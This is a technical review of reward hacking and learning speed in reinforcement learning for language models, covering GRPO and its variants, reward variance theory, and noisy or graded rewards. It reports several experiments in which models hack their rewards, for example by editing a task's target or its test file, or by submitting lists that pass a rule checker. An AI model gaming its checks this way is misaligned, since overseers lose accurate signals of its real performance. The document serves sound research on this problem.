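# Reward hacking and learning speed when rewards are made continuous or noisy

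## Rewards, reward hacking and the claimed trade-off

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model answers a question, a scoring procedure gives the answer a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure is often a checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the submitted code against tests. It returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Research papers call the checker a "verifier" and the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

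Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing no better, or worse, at the intended task. Pass/fail rewards are reputed to be hard to hack but slow to learn from, and researchers have tried to speed up learning by adding random noise, partial credit or the output of a second neural network. The evidence on whether this reputation is accurate is mostly separate from the evidence on whether the additions create new ways to hack the reward.

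### From prompt to update

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the prompt and the text so far. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the reward is typically zero until the answer ends. The whole answer then receives a single reward. A solution of two thousand tokens with a mistake in the middle scores 0, but that score doesn't show where the mistake is.

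A bare score is also hard to interpret, since a 1 on a question that the model always gets right is no news. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, deals with this by training a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with a comparison among the model's own answers. The resulting algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four operations:

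1. Sample a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. Score each answer, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the update small.

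If one answer in a group of eight is correct, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875 / 0.33, about +2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125 / 0.33, about −0.38. The one large positive advantage balances the seven small negative ones. With four correct answers out of eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success extra weight.

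If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A same-outcome group like this takes as much computation as any other but contributes no learning signal.

The formula does not require rewards to be 0 or 1. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a neural network. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularised training against checkers, sampled 16 per question and used rules to score answers to reasoning tasks.

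### What counts as reward hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small programming task with a deliberate loophole. The model receives one file containing some numbers and a target, say 2, 3 and 7 with a target of 23, and a second file containing a test function. It must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target, such as 3 × 7 + 2. But its output can alter both files, so it can instead change the target to 12 and submit 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the test function so that it always returns True. The checker runs the test with these changes and returns 1. A second check, which is not used in training, compares the expression with the original numbers and target and returns 0.

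Changing the target is an exploit, a behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. The submission itself is an accepted error, a wrong answer that the checker passes, which many papers call a "false positive". After training with GRPO, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target. But six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly in this way improved at the arithmetic and did not use the loophole.

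The standard formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the average measured reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

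In other words, a reward is hackable if some change of policy increases it while lowering the true value. Their example is a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot's reward is 1 for each room. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the true value from 3 to 2.5. This reward is simple, discrete and free of noise, but it is hackable because it treats rooms of different value as equal.

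The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically. By that standard any pass/fail reward with an imperfect checker is hackable, so calling one hackable is not very informative. It seems more useful to ask whether training from a given starting model actually reaches the exploits. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closer to this by counting a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of a base policy. Experimenters mostly use a looser definition and count every error the checker accepts as a hack. This includes cases where a model replaces its failures with edited targets, so that its measured reward rises while its arithmetic gets neither better nor worse.

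### Where a reward comes from and how fine it is

A rule-based reward is computed with fixed rules, such as matching a known answer or running tests, without a learned model. A reward model is a neural network that scores each answer, usually after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Either kind of reward can be discrete or continuous, but papers often treat "rule-based" as meaning "discrete" and "learned" as meaning "continuous", because the best-known rules return 0 or 1 and most reward models return real numbers.

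*DeepSeek-R1* itself contains a counterexample, a rule that scores the model's reasoning by the proportion of words in the intended language. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two forms of a distance rule while teaching a model to draw points and lines on images. One form gave credit only if the mark landed within a distance of 10 from the right place, while the other gave steadily less credit as the distance grew. The model used its point-marking tool an average of 0.23 times per sample under the pass/fail form and 0.64 times under the continuous form. More tool use does not necessarily mean better drawing, but neither form used a network for scoring, so the difference came from how finely the rule scored distance.

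Learned models can also give discrete rewards. A language model used as a judge can return only pass or fail. *Echo-N1* (2025), on training models for empathetic conversation, converted a reward model's continuous output into discrete rewards and reports better results and reward hacking that began later.

Errors in a reward can be fresh noise or fixed errors. Fresh noise is a random number with mean zero, drawn anew each time an answer is scored and independent of the answer. A fixed error recurs whenever the same kind of answer comes up, so a model can learn it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make nearly the same distinction between random noise and "systematic" errors, and they tested both in experiments on decimal sums. When they flipped the checker's verdicts at random at moderate rates, training took longer and ended at about the same level.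 When they made the checker pass any answer that contained the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true score fell almost to zero.

Flipped verdicts are not strictly fresh noise, because they pull the average rewards of right and wrong answers closer together, but they favour no particular kind of wrong answer. Reward hacking depends on whether an error recurs, not on how random it looks. If a scorer drew a random number for each possible answer once and reused it, the numbers would look like noise but act as a fixed error, because certain wrong answers would score well every time and training could find them.

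### The trade-off as its proponents state it

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for the trade-off. They describe the rule-based reward of *DeepSeek-R1* as a "perfect" system that models can't hack because it is simple and unbiased. Its drawback, they argue, is that it is discrete. Early in training nearly every answer fails, so whole groups receive identical rewards and the gradient (the direction and size of the parameter update) shrinks towards zero. When an answer of a kind that used to fail then passes, it receives an outsized advantage and the gradient spikes. They recorded both vanishing and spiking gradients while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, and they blame the alternation between the two for slow and unstable learning.

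In the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat much the same view as settled. They rate rule-based rewards low on both hacking risk and signal density, and reward models medium on hacking risk and high on signal density. They recommend supplementing the pass/fail reward with a light model that scores intermediate steps, and adding noise on hard tasks. They also rate rule-based rewards "high" on sample efficiency, but by this they mean that rules need no human annotation, not that the model needs fewer training steps.

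The trade-off bundles together at least three claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

- Rule-based pass/fail rewards resist hacking. *Countdown-Code* refutes the strong version, since its reward is a rule with two values. A comparative version, that such rewards resist hacking better than reward models do, is more plausible, and it is the one behind DeepSeek's decision to keep neural reward models out of its reasoning training.
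- Discreteness causes the slowness. The rival explanation is that the questions are too hard for the model. If no answer in a group is correct there is no success to reinforce, and a finer score helps only if it ranks the failures by something that leads towards success.
- A remedy can restore the speed without adding exploits.

Whether faster learning means less resistance to hacking depends on where that resistance comes from. If it comes from using a rule, which leaves no network to exploit, then a model trained with a graded rule might learn faster without any loss of safety, and the trade-off would mostly disappear. If it comes from the coarseness of the score, as *Echo-N1* suggests in calling discrete rewards intrinsically harder to exploit, then every step towards finer scores gives up some protection. The cleaning robot is evidence against a general rule that coarser scores are safer,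 though a toy example cannot show how often coarse scores hurt in practice.

The remedies differ in what they add to the reward. Reward dithering, the method of Wei and colleagues, adds fresh noise to each reward before GRPO compares the answers. The noise contains no information about the answers, so it can speed up learning only indirectly.

A graded reward has many levels that depend on the answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, studied the most common one in programming, the share of tests passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9, where a pass/fail reward would give 0. The extra levels carry real information about the answer, but they may reward the wrong behaviour. *Agnostics* (2025) tried giving 0.2 to programs that ran without crashing but printed a wrong result. The trained models often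 wrote programs that printed a fixed string such as "0", regardless of the problem.

The remaining remedy is a learned continuous score. Pan and colleagues describe the Qwen2.5-Math models as trained on a pass/fail reward combined with a reward model's score for the whole solution. Such a score can separate two wrong answers by the quality of their reasoning, but it also introduces the reward model's mistakes, which are fixed errors.

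### Measuring speed and hacking

Learning efficiency is the number of training steps or sampled answers a model needs to reach a given level of true performance. Most papers count steps, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable because the number of answers per step varies. One step used 512 answers in *DeepSeek-R1* and 1,024 in the experiments of Li, Liu and colleagues. Efficiency has to be measured against true performance because training reward rises with hacks as well as with correct answers.

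Faster learning also doesn't guarantee a better final result. In the main experiment of Li, Liu and colleagues, which used GRPO and a model of seven billion parameters, the share-of-tests reward was clearly ahead early on. After 768 steps, 40.9% of single attempts passed every test with that reward, against 40.6% with the pass/fail reward. A much shorter run would have made the share-of-tests reward look clearly better.

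Measuring hacking requires two scores for each answer, one from the checker and one from a trustworthy check. The simplest statistic, which Khalifa and colleagues use, is the share of all answers that pass the checker but fail the trustworthy check. Others use the share of accepted answers that fail the trustworthy check, which *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) averages over prompts. If training doubles the number of accepted answers without changing the proportion of them that are wrong, the first share doubles and the second doesn't change.

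*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how measured reward, hacking and correct answers are related. If p is the share of answers that the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. If p rises from 40% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the measured reward goes up by half, but correct answers drop from 36% to 30%.

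When a task has no exact check that is easy to run, researchers can still build one that is stricter than the ordinary checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". The ordinary checker tests only whether the submitted rule labels the given trains correctly, so a bare list ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound") passes. Their second check renames the trains and cars, which makes a list fail but doesn't affect a real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

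Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because a test that uses the ordinary checker counts every list as a success. A sound test helps, but it does not measure hacking directly. A low score may mean that the model hacked or that it failed to learn, and a rising score does not rule out hacking. For example, correct answers could rise from 40% to 50% of the total while wrong answers that the checker accepts rise from zero to 20%. An exploit may also depend on something found only in the training environment, such as an editable test file, and so not show up on a benchmark that lacks it.

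Moya and colleagues prove that training logs cannot reveal reward hacking if they contain no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. Any monitor that relies on such logs will raise the alarm exactly as often when hacks are present as when every accepted answer is correct. Detecting hacks requires information from outside the logs, such as an audit that checks which answers in a sample of accepted ones are actually correct.

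## Theory of learning speed under pass/fail rewards

GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all pass or all fail, and the argument that pass/fail rewards are slow to learn from starts from this fact. How often such groups occur depends on the group size G and on p, the model's success rate on the prompt.

### How often a group carries no signal

If the answers are independent, all G of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

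$$P(\text{same outcome}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With G = 8 and p = 0.1, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so about 57% of groups contain both passes and failures and therefore carry a signal. With p = 0.01, the second term is 0.92, and only about 8% of groups carry a signal. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time produces a signal as rarely as one it solves 1% of the time.

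| Success rate p | Groups with a signal, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. When success is very rare, the share of useful groups is roughly the group size times the success rate (G × p), so going from 8 answers per group to 64 makes about eight times as many groups useful but also takes eight times as much sampling.

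*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. On average, 44% of groups of eight attempts would carry no signal, compared with 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Easy problems contribute to this as well as hard ones, since the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and 4.0% never. Bay and Yearick assume that these 11.2% would give no signal at any group size. That is probably too pessimistic, because the model has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row on a problem with a true success rate of 1%.

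### Discarding same-outcome groups

The most direct remedy is to change which groups enter the update and keep the reward as it is. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this with dynamic sampling. The trainer samples a group of answers for each prompt, discards groups whose answers all pass or all fail, and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Yu, Zhang and colleagues used this method because the number of prompts with all answers correct kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier.

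They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of American math competition problems. Dynamic sampling raised the score from 42 to 50. It was the last of several changes they added one at a time, so the eight-point gain measures its effect on top of the others and might have been different if they had added the changes in another order.

The cost is extra answers. For prompts that all have success rate p, the trainer must sample on average

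$$\frac{G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

answers to obtain one mixed group. With G = 8 this is about 14 answers at p = 0.1 and 104 at p = 0.01. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a variant that keeps sampling the same prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure. That takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5, 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. A real training set mixes easy and hard prompts, and the overhead is milder. In the experiments of *LSPO* (2025), 60% of prompts survived the filter and sampling cost rose by roughly 60%.

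Whether this slows training depends on how speed is measured. Yu and colleagues argue that sampling more prompts in parallel adds little time because the longest answers dominate generation time, and they report that training converged sooner. But results with dynamic sampling usually count only the steps that update the model. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that the number of sampling steps can be several times larger, for instance five times. A survey by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cites measurements in which sampling answers took between 70% and over 90% of a training step's time.

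This filter also does not always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), plain GRPO did better than GRPO with the filter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Some methods try to predict which prompts will yield mixed groups, so the trainer can skip the others. According to Gholipour and colleagues, GRESO, which uses each prompt's past rewards, needed up to 3.35 times fewer answers with almost no change in accuracy. Another method, KGPS, also models how success rates drift as the policy changes, and it needed 83% fewer answers than dynamic sampling. Both methods change the mix of prompts that the model trains on, so preserved accuracy in these experiments does not guarantee that training still optimizes the original objective. The model's performance can also decline unnoticed on prompts that the trainer has permanently dropped.

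All these methods recover some learning speed without changing the reward, so they add no new way to earn it, including by hacking.

### Three uses of the standard deviation

GRPO has two well-known relatives that differ in how they treat the group's standard deviation, σ. One is DAPO. The other is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced to remove two biases from the algorithm. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward but does not divide by σ. (It also drops a division by answer length, which is a separate matter.)

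For pass/fail rewards the difference has an exact form, which Bay and Yearick derive. Suppose k of the G answers pass. Then σ = √(k(G − k))/G, each passing answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each failing one has an advantage of −√(k/(G − k)). Write s₊ for the average direction in parameter space that makes the passing answers more likely, and s₋ for the same average over the failing answers. Weighting each answer's direction by its advantage and averaging over the group gives

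$$\text{GRPO update} = \sigma\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. DAPO keeps GRPO's division and replaces any group in which σ is zero.

| Method | Treatment of σ | Factor with 1 pass in 8 | Factor with 4 passes in 8 | Same-outcome group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | divides by it | 0.33 | 0.50 | no update |
| Dr. GRPO | no division | 0.11 | 0.25 | no update |
| DAPO | divides by it | 0.33 | 0.50 | replaced |

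An evenly split group produces the largest factor under all three methods. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows the gap between even and uneven splits. A group with one pass in eight has 66% of an even split's factor under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues object to this bias because it gives questions that are very easy or very hard for the model more weight than they would receive if training maximised the success rate.

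Bay and Yearick show that, as groups grow large, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards makes GRPO in effect maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. That function is steepest where p is close to 0 or 1. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 in 150 steps, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. DAPO was the fastest of the three but sampled 3.5 times as many answers. The division, which one paper calls a bias, can therefore also speed up learning on hard prompts.

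The formula also complicates Wei and colleagues' explanation of gradient spikes by the outsized advantage of a rare success. Only one answer in the group has that advantage, and the group's factor of 0.33 is smaller than that of an even split. If the gradient spikes, the cause is more likely the contrast with steps in which nearly every group was silent, or a large difference between s₊ and s₋, which is to be expected when the successful answer was improbable. (The formula covers the first update after sampling and leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each change.)

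*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that even in groups that survive the filter, correct answers to hard prompts receive too small an advantage on average, and that dividing by σ does not correct this. For example, a group of eight that survives the filter has a measured success rate of at least 1/8, so a correct answer's advantage can never exceed √7, or about 2.65. If the true success rate is 1%, the advantage computed from that rate would be √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.9.

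### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Same-outcome groups occur by chance in sampling and would almost disappear with enough answers per prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that learning can be slow even if the trainer knows the exact gradient, as if it could sample every possible answer. They studied how long the average true reward takes to rise by a fixed amount. Two properties of the training reward matter in their analysis.

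Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks in the same order as the true reward does. It depends only on order, so a reward that gives three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 is perfectly accurate if that order is right.

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are for the answers that the model is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

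Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy π. The variance therefore depends on both the reward and the model. Two answers with very different scores add little to the variance if the model almost never gives one of them.

Theorem 1 is a lower bound on the training time. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, then the time until the average reward on any given prompt has risen by a set amount γ is

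$$t_\gamma = \Omega\big(V^{-1/3}\big)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least, up to a constant", and the constant depends on γ, the length of the answers, the network and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training.

The proof relies on softmax, the operation language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities. With a softmax policy, the gradient of the average reward shrinks towards zero as the reward variance does. A small initial gradient alone would still allow learning to start slowly and then speed up. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and the model stays in a region where the average reward barely changes.

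Theorem 2 shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, and some almost completely inaccurate reward makes it rise fast. The slow reward ranks every answer correctly but gives almost the same score to all the answers that the model is likely to produce. The fast one gives a high score to one good answer, which is enough for the true reward to rise even though it ranks nearly all the others wrongly. Training with the fast reward takes time at most proportional to 1/q, where q is the starting probability of that good answer.

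These results assume exact gradients, which rule out sampling noise and therefore same-outcome groups. Theorem 1 covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time, but Theorem 2 assumes a tabular policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, so the policy cannot generalise from one answer to similar ones. Theorem 1 is also only a lower bound, so although low variance guarantees slow learning, learning can still be slow when variance is high. Finally, Theorem 1 concerns the plain average reward, whereas GRPO divides by σ, which changes the objective and cancels any uniform scaling of the scores.

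### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five more reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the Pythia model's own answers from all to none. They also built a sixth reward by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which made it perfectly accurate but low in variance. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained the Pythia model three times with each one, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

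The squeezed reward, with a variance of 0.111, raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The reward model trained entirely on Pythia's own answers had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66% of pairs of such answers correctly. After one pass through the data, variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, accuracy on the model's own answers at −0.28, and the average of variance and accuracy at 0.94, the highest of the measures. These correlations are rough because they come from so few rewards, and the negative one is largely due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to learn from.

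ArmoRM, which served as the true reward, had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained reward models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training. Under the imperfect rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. The experiment therefore shows both faster early learning and later reward hacking, but only for learned scores.

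Another experiment used four public reward models and several starting models from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model depended on the starting model, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance of the reward models for every starting model and produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

None of these experiments included a pass/fail reward, since even the stand-in for the true reward was a continuous learned score. Razin and colleagues note that their analysis does not depend on where the reward comes from, but they leave applying it to checkable tasks to future work. Wei and colleagues have already used the theorems to justify adding noise to pass/fail rewards.

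### Is discreteness the cause?

It would be natural to read Theorem 1 as a case against pass/fail rewards and in favour of continuous ones. The arithmetic of variance points the other way. Take any reward r between 0 and 1 with mean m. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so the average of r² is at most m, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

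The two sides are equal only if r always equals its own square, so r must always be 0 or 1. A pass/fail reward therefore has the highest possible variance for its mean. At a mean of 0.1, its variance is 0.09. A continuous reward spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 has the same mean but a variance of 0.0033, about 27 times smaller.

For a pass/fail reward, m is the success rate p, so the variance is p(1 − p). It is small only when success is very rare or nearly certain, and the same-outcome formula also gives its worst values there. So learning is slow because of the match between model and prompt, not because the reward has two values. A proof by Razin and colleagues illustrates this. To show that different starting policies need different rewards, they construct a reward with only two values, a high score for one good answer and the same low score for every other answer. Under this reward, a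 policy learns quickly if it already gives the good answer a reasonable probability, and arbitrarily slowly if that probability is negligible.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to a direct test. The task was to find a path through a graph in which ten branches, each ten nodes long, spread out from a centre. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found the right path, so every answer scored 0. Dr. GRPO made no progress, as expected, and three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of these score each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, which they estimate by sampling continuations. No continuation succeeded, so the step scores, which were meant to provide a dense reward, were also zero. When stronger models supplied the continuations, at least half of the step scores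 were nonzero, but training still failed and the answers often degenerated into repeated characters.

When an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, were added to the training set, the model learned to solve the hard graphs under the same pass/fail reward. The reward's discreteness therefore cannot have been what blocked learning. This fits Theorem 1, where V is an average over all training prompts, so easier prompts raise it for the whole set. The choice of easy graphs mattered, though. From graphs with only two branches, or with branches of two nodes, the model learned shortcuts that did not carry over to the hard graphs. The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, but it is unusually clean because the same reward failed without the easier graphs and succeeded with them.

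### How a graded reward can still help

The maximum-variance argument compares rewards with the same mean, and partial credit usually changes the mean. Suppose that a full pass earns 1, and that failing answers earn partial credit with mean f and variance v. The total variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p(1-p)(1-f)^2 + (1-p)\,v$$

Partial credit always shrinks the first term, which comes from the gap in reward between passing and failing answers. The second term comes from differences in reward among failing answers, so it is zero under a pass/fail reward.

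If a prompt has a success rate of 1% and half of the failing answers receive a score of 0.5 instead of 0, the reward variance rises from 0.0099 to 0.067, nearly seven times as much. The share of groups of eight answers that provide a learning signal rises from 8% to 99%. But about 92% of the resulting variance is between failures, which helps only if the better-scoring failures lead towards a correct answer. The variance between passes and failures falls by nearly half. Some researchers have replied to Razin and colleagues that the source of variance matters as well as its amount.

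In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to give partial credit only for real progress. For problems that the model solved less than half the time, they added a chain of sub-questions with known answers. A sub-answer earned credit only if it and all the earlier ones were correct, so the model could not collect points by guessing late steps. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 65.9% accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks after this training, against 55.8% after GRPO with the final answer alone. The sub-questions also appeared in the prompt and served as hints, so the experiment does not show how much of the ten-point gain came from the graded reward.

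Because GRPO divides by σ, it can give small partial credit as much weight as full credit. If no answer in a group of eight passes and four earn partial credit of 0.5, the advantages are +1 and −1, exactly as if those four had been fully correct. The advantages would be the same if the partial credit were 0.01. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ, partial credit of 0.01 would produce advantages of only ±0.005. Keeping partial credit small as a precaution therefore gives little protection under GRPO on the hardest prompts, where partial credit is often the only signal in the group.

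## Theory of which reward changes alter what can be exploited

Training pushes up a model's average reward, so a change to the reward creates or removes an exploit in the training objective only if it changes the average reward of some answers relative to others. Partial credit does this by design, but noise drawn anew each time an answer is scored does not.

### Fresh noise and fixed errors

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let ε be fresh noise. Averaged over the noise, the answer earns

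$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)+\varepsilon \mid x,y] = r(x,y) + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = r(x,y)$$

Fresh noise does not change the average reward of any answer, so it does not change the average reward of any policy. Skalse and colleagues define hackability by comparing only the average rewards of policies, so by their definition the same policies are open to hacking with or without fresh noise. If editing the target in *Countdown-Code* earned 1 before the noise was added, it still earns 1 on average, and an honest failure still earns 0 on average.

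Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make the same argument about models that generate images. Earlier researchers had tried to prevent reward hacking with dropout, which switches off a random part of the reward model each time it scores an image. Hacking continued even at dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues explain this by averaging over the random choices. The average is itself a fixed reward, and training maximises it like any other. (By reward hacking they mean a collapse into near-identical images, but the averaging step does not depend on that.)

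Any randomised scorer can be split into an average score for each answer and noise that averages to zero. Only the average score can make an answer an exploit in the objective. Dropout can change this average as well as add noise, because a network with parts missing need not give the same score on average as the full network. It may therefore replace one set of exploits with another.

A fixed error changes that average. Suppose a scorer always gives three equally wrong answers +0.01, 0 and −0.01. In every group made up of these three, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. After 100 such groups, the first answer's advantages add up to +122. If the scorer instead drew the three numbers afresh for each group, the sum would average zero and typically lie between about −10 and +10. The sum grows in proportion to the number of groups when the error is fixed, but its typical size grows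 only with the square root of that number when the error is random.

A correct answer earns 1, which is still more than any of the three, so this fixed error does not change the best possible policy. The error matters on prompts where the model never finds the correct answer, because learning to collect the +0.01 there is mild reward hacking. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with deliberate side rewards. When every answer in a group fails, a small bonus for brevity determines all the advantages, so training favours shorter wrong answers. For this reason, the paper's experiments use pass/fail rewards wherever possible.

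### Drift in same-outcome groups

The averaging argument applies to the objective, but a training run takes finite steps based on a few sampled answers. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, noise affects these steps more than its size suggests.

Suppose all four answers in a group fail, and the trainer adds noise of +0.03, −0.01, −0.04 and +0.02 to their rewards. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.027, so the advantages are +1.10, −0.37, −1.46 and +0.73. The model would have received no update without the noise, but now receives one of ordinary size that is unrelated to the quality of the answers. As with small partial credit, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so noise ten times smaller would produce practically the same advantages. This does not happen under Dr. GRPO, which omits that division.

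Each of these advantages averages to zero, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and the noise affects every answer in the same way. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the stronger result that when rewards are pure coin flips, each advantage is distributed symmetrically around zero. In groups of 16, its average absolute value is 0.97. The model therefore takes steps of normal length in random directions.

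The argument requires the noise to have the same distribution for every answer, not just a mean of zero. Suppose that, of eight failing answers, seven always score 0 and the eighth scores +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. All eight average zero. But when only one answer differs from the rest, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 or −2.65, regardless of the size of the difference. The eighth answer's advantage therefore averages −2.1, and training makes that answer less likely even though it is no worse than the others. Reward dithering avoids this problem because it draws all its noise from one distribution. A language-model judge might still cause it if its verdicts vary more on some answers than on others.

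### What clipping does to the drift

GRPO limits each update by clipping. Once a token's probability has risen a set fraction, often 20%, above its value when the model sampled the answer, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. A token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. If random updates often reach this limit, they could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the old and new probabilities are still equal, so this bias can arise only when the trainer makes several updates from the same answers.

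Chen and colleagues dispute that the model learns anything from this bias. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would add up to more than the unclipped part after about 300 updates. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved with clipping turned off, so the improvement does not require the bias.

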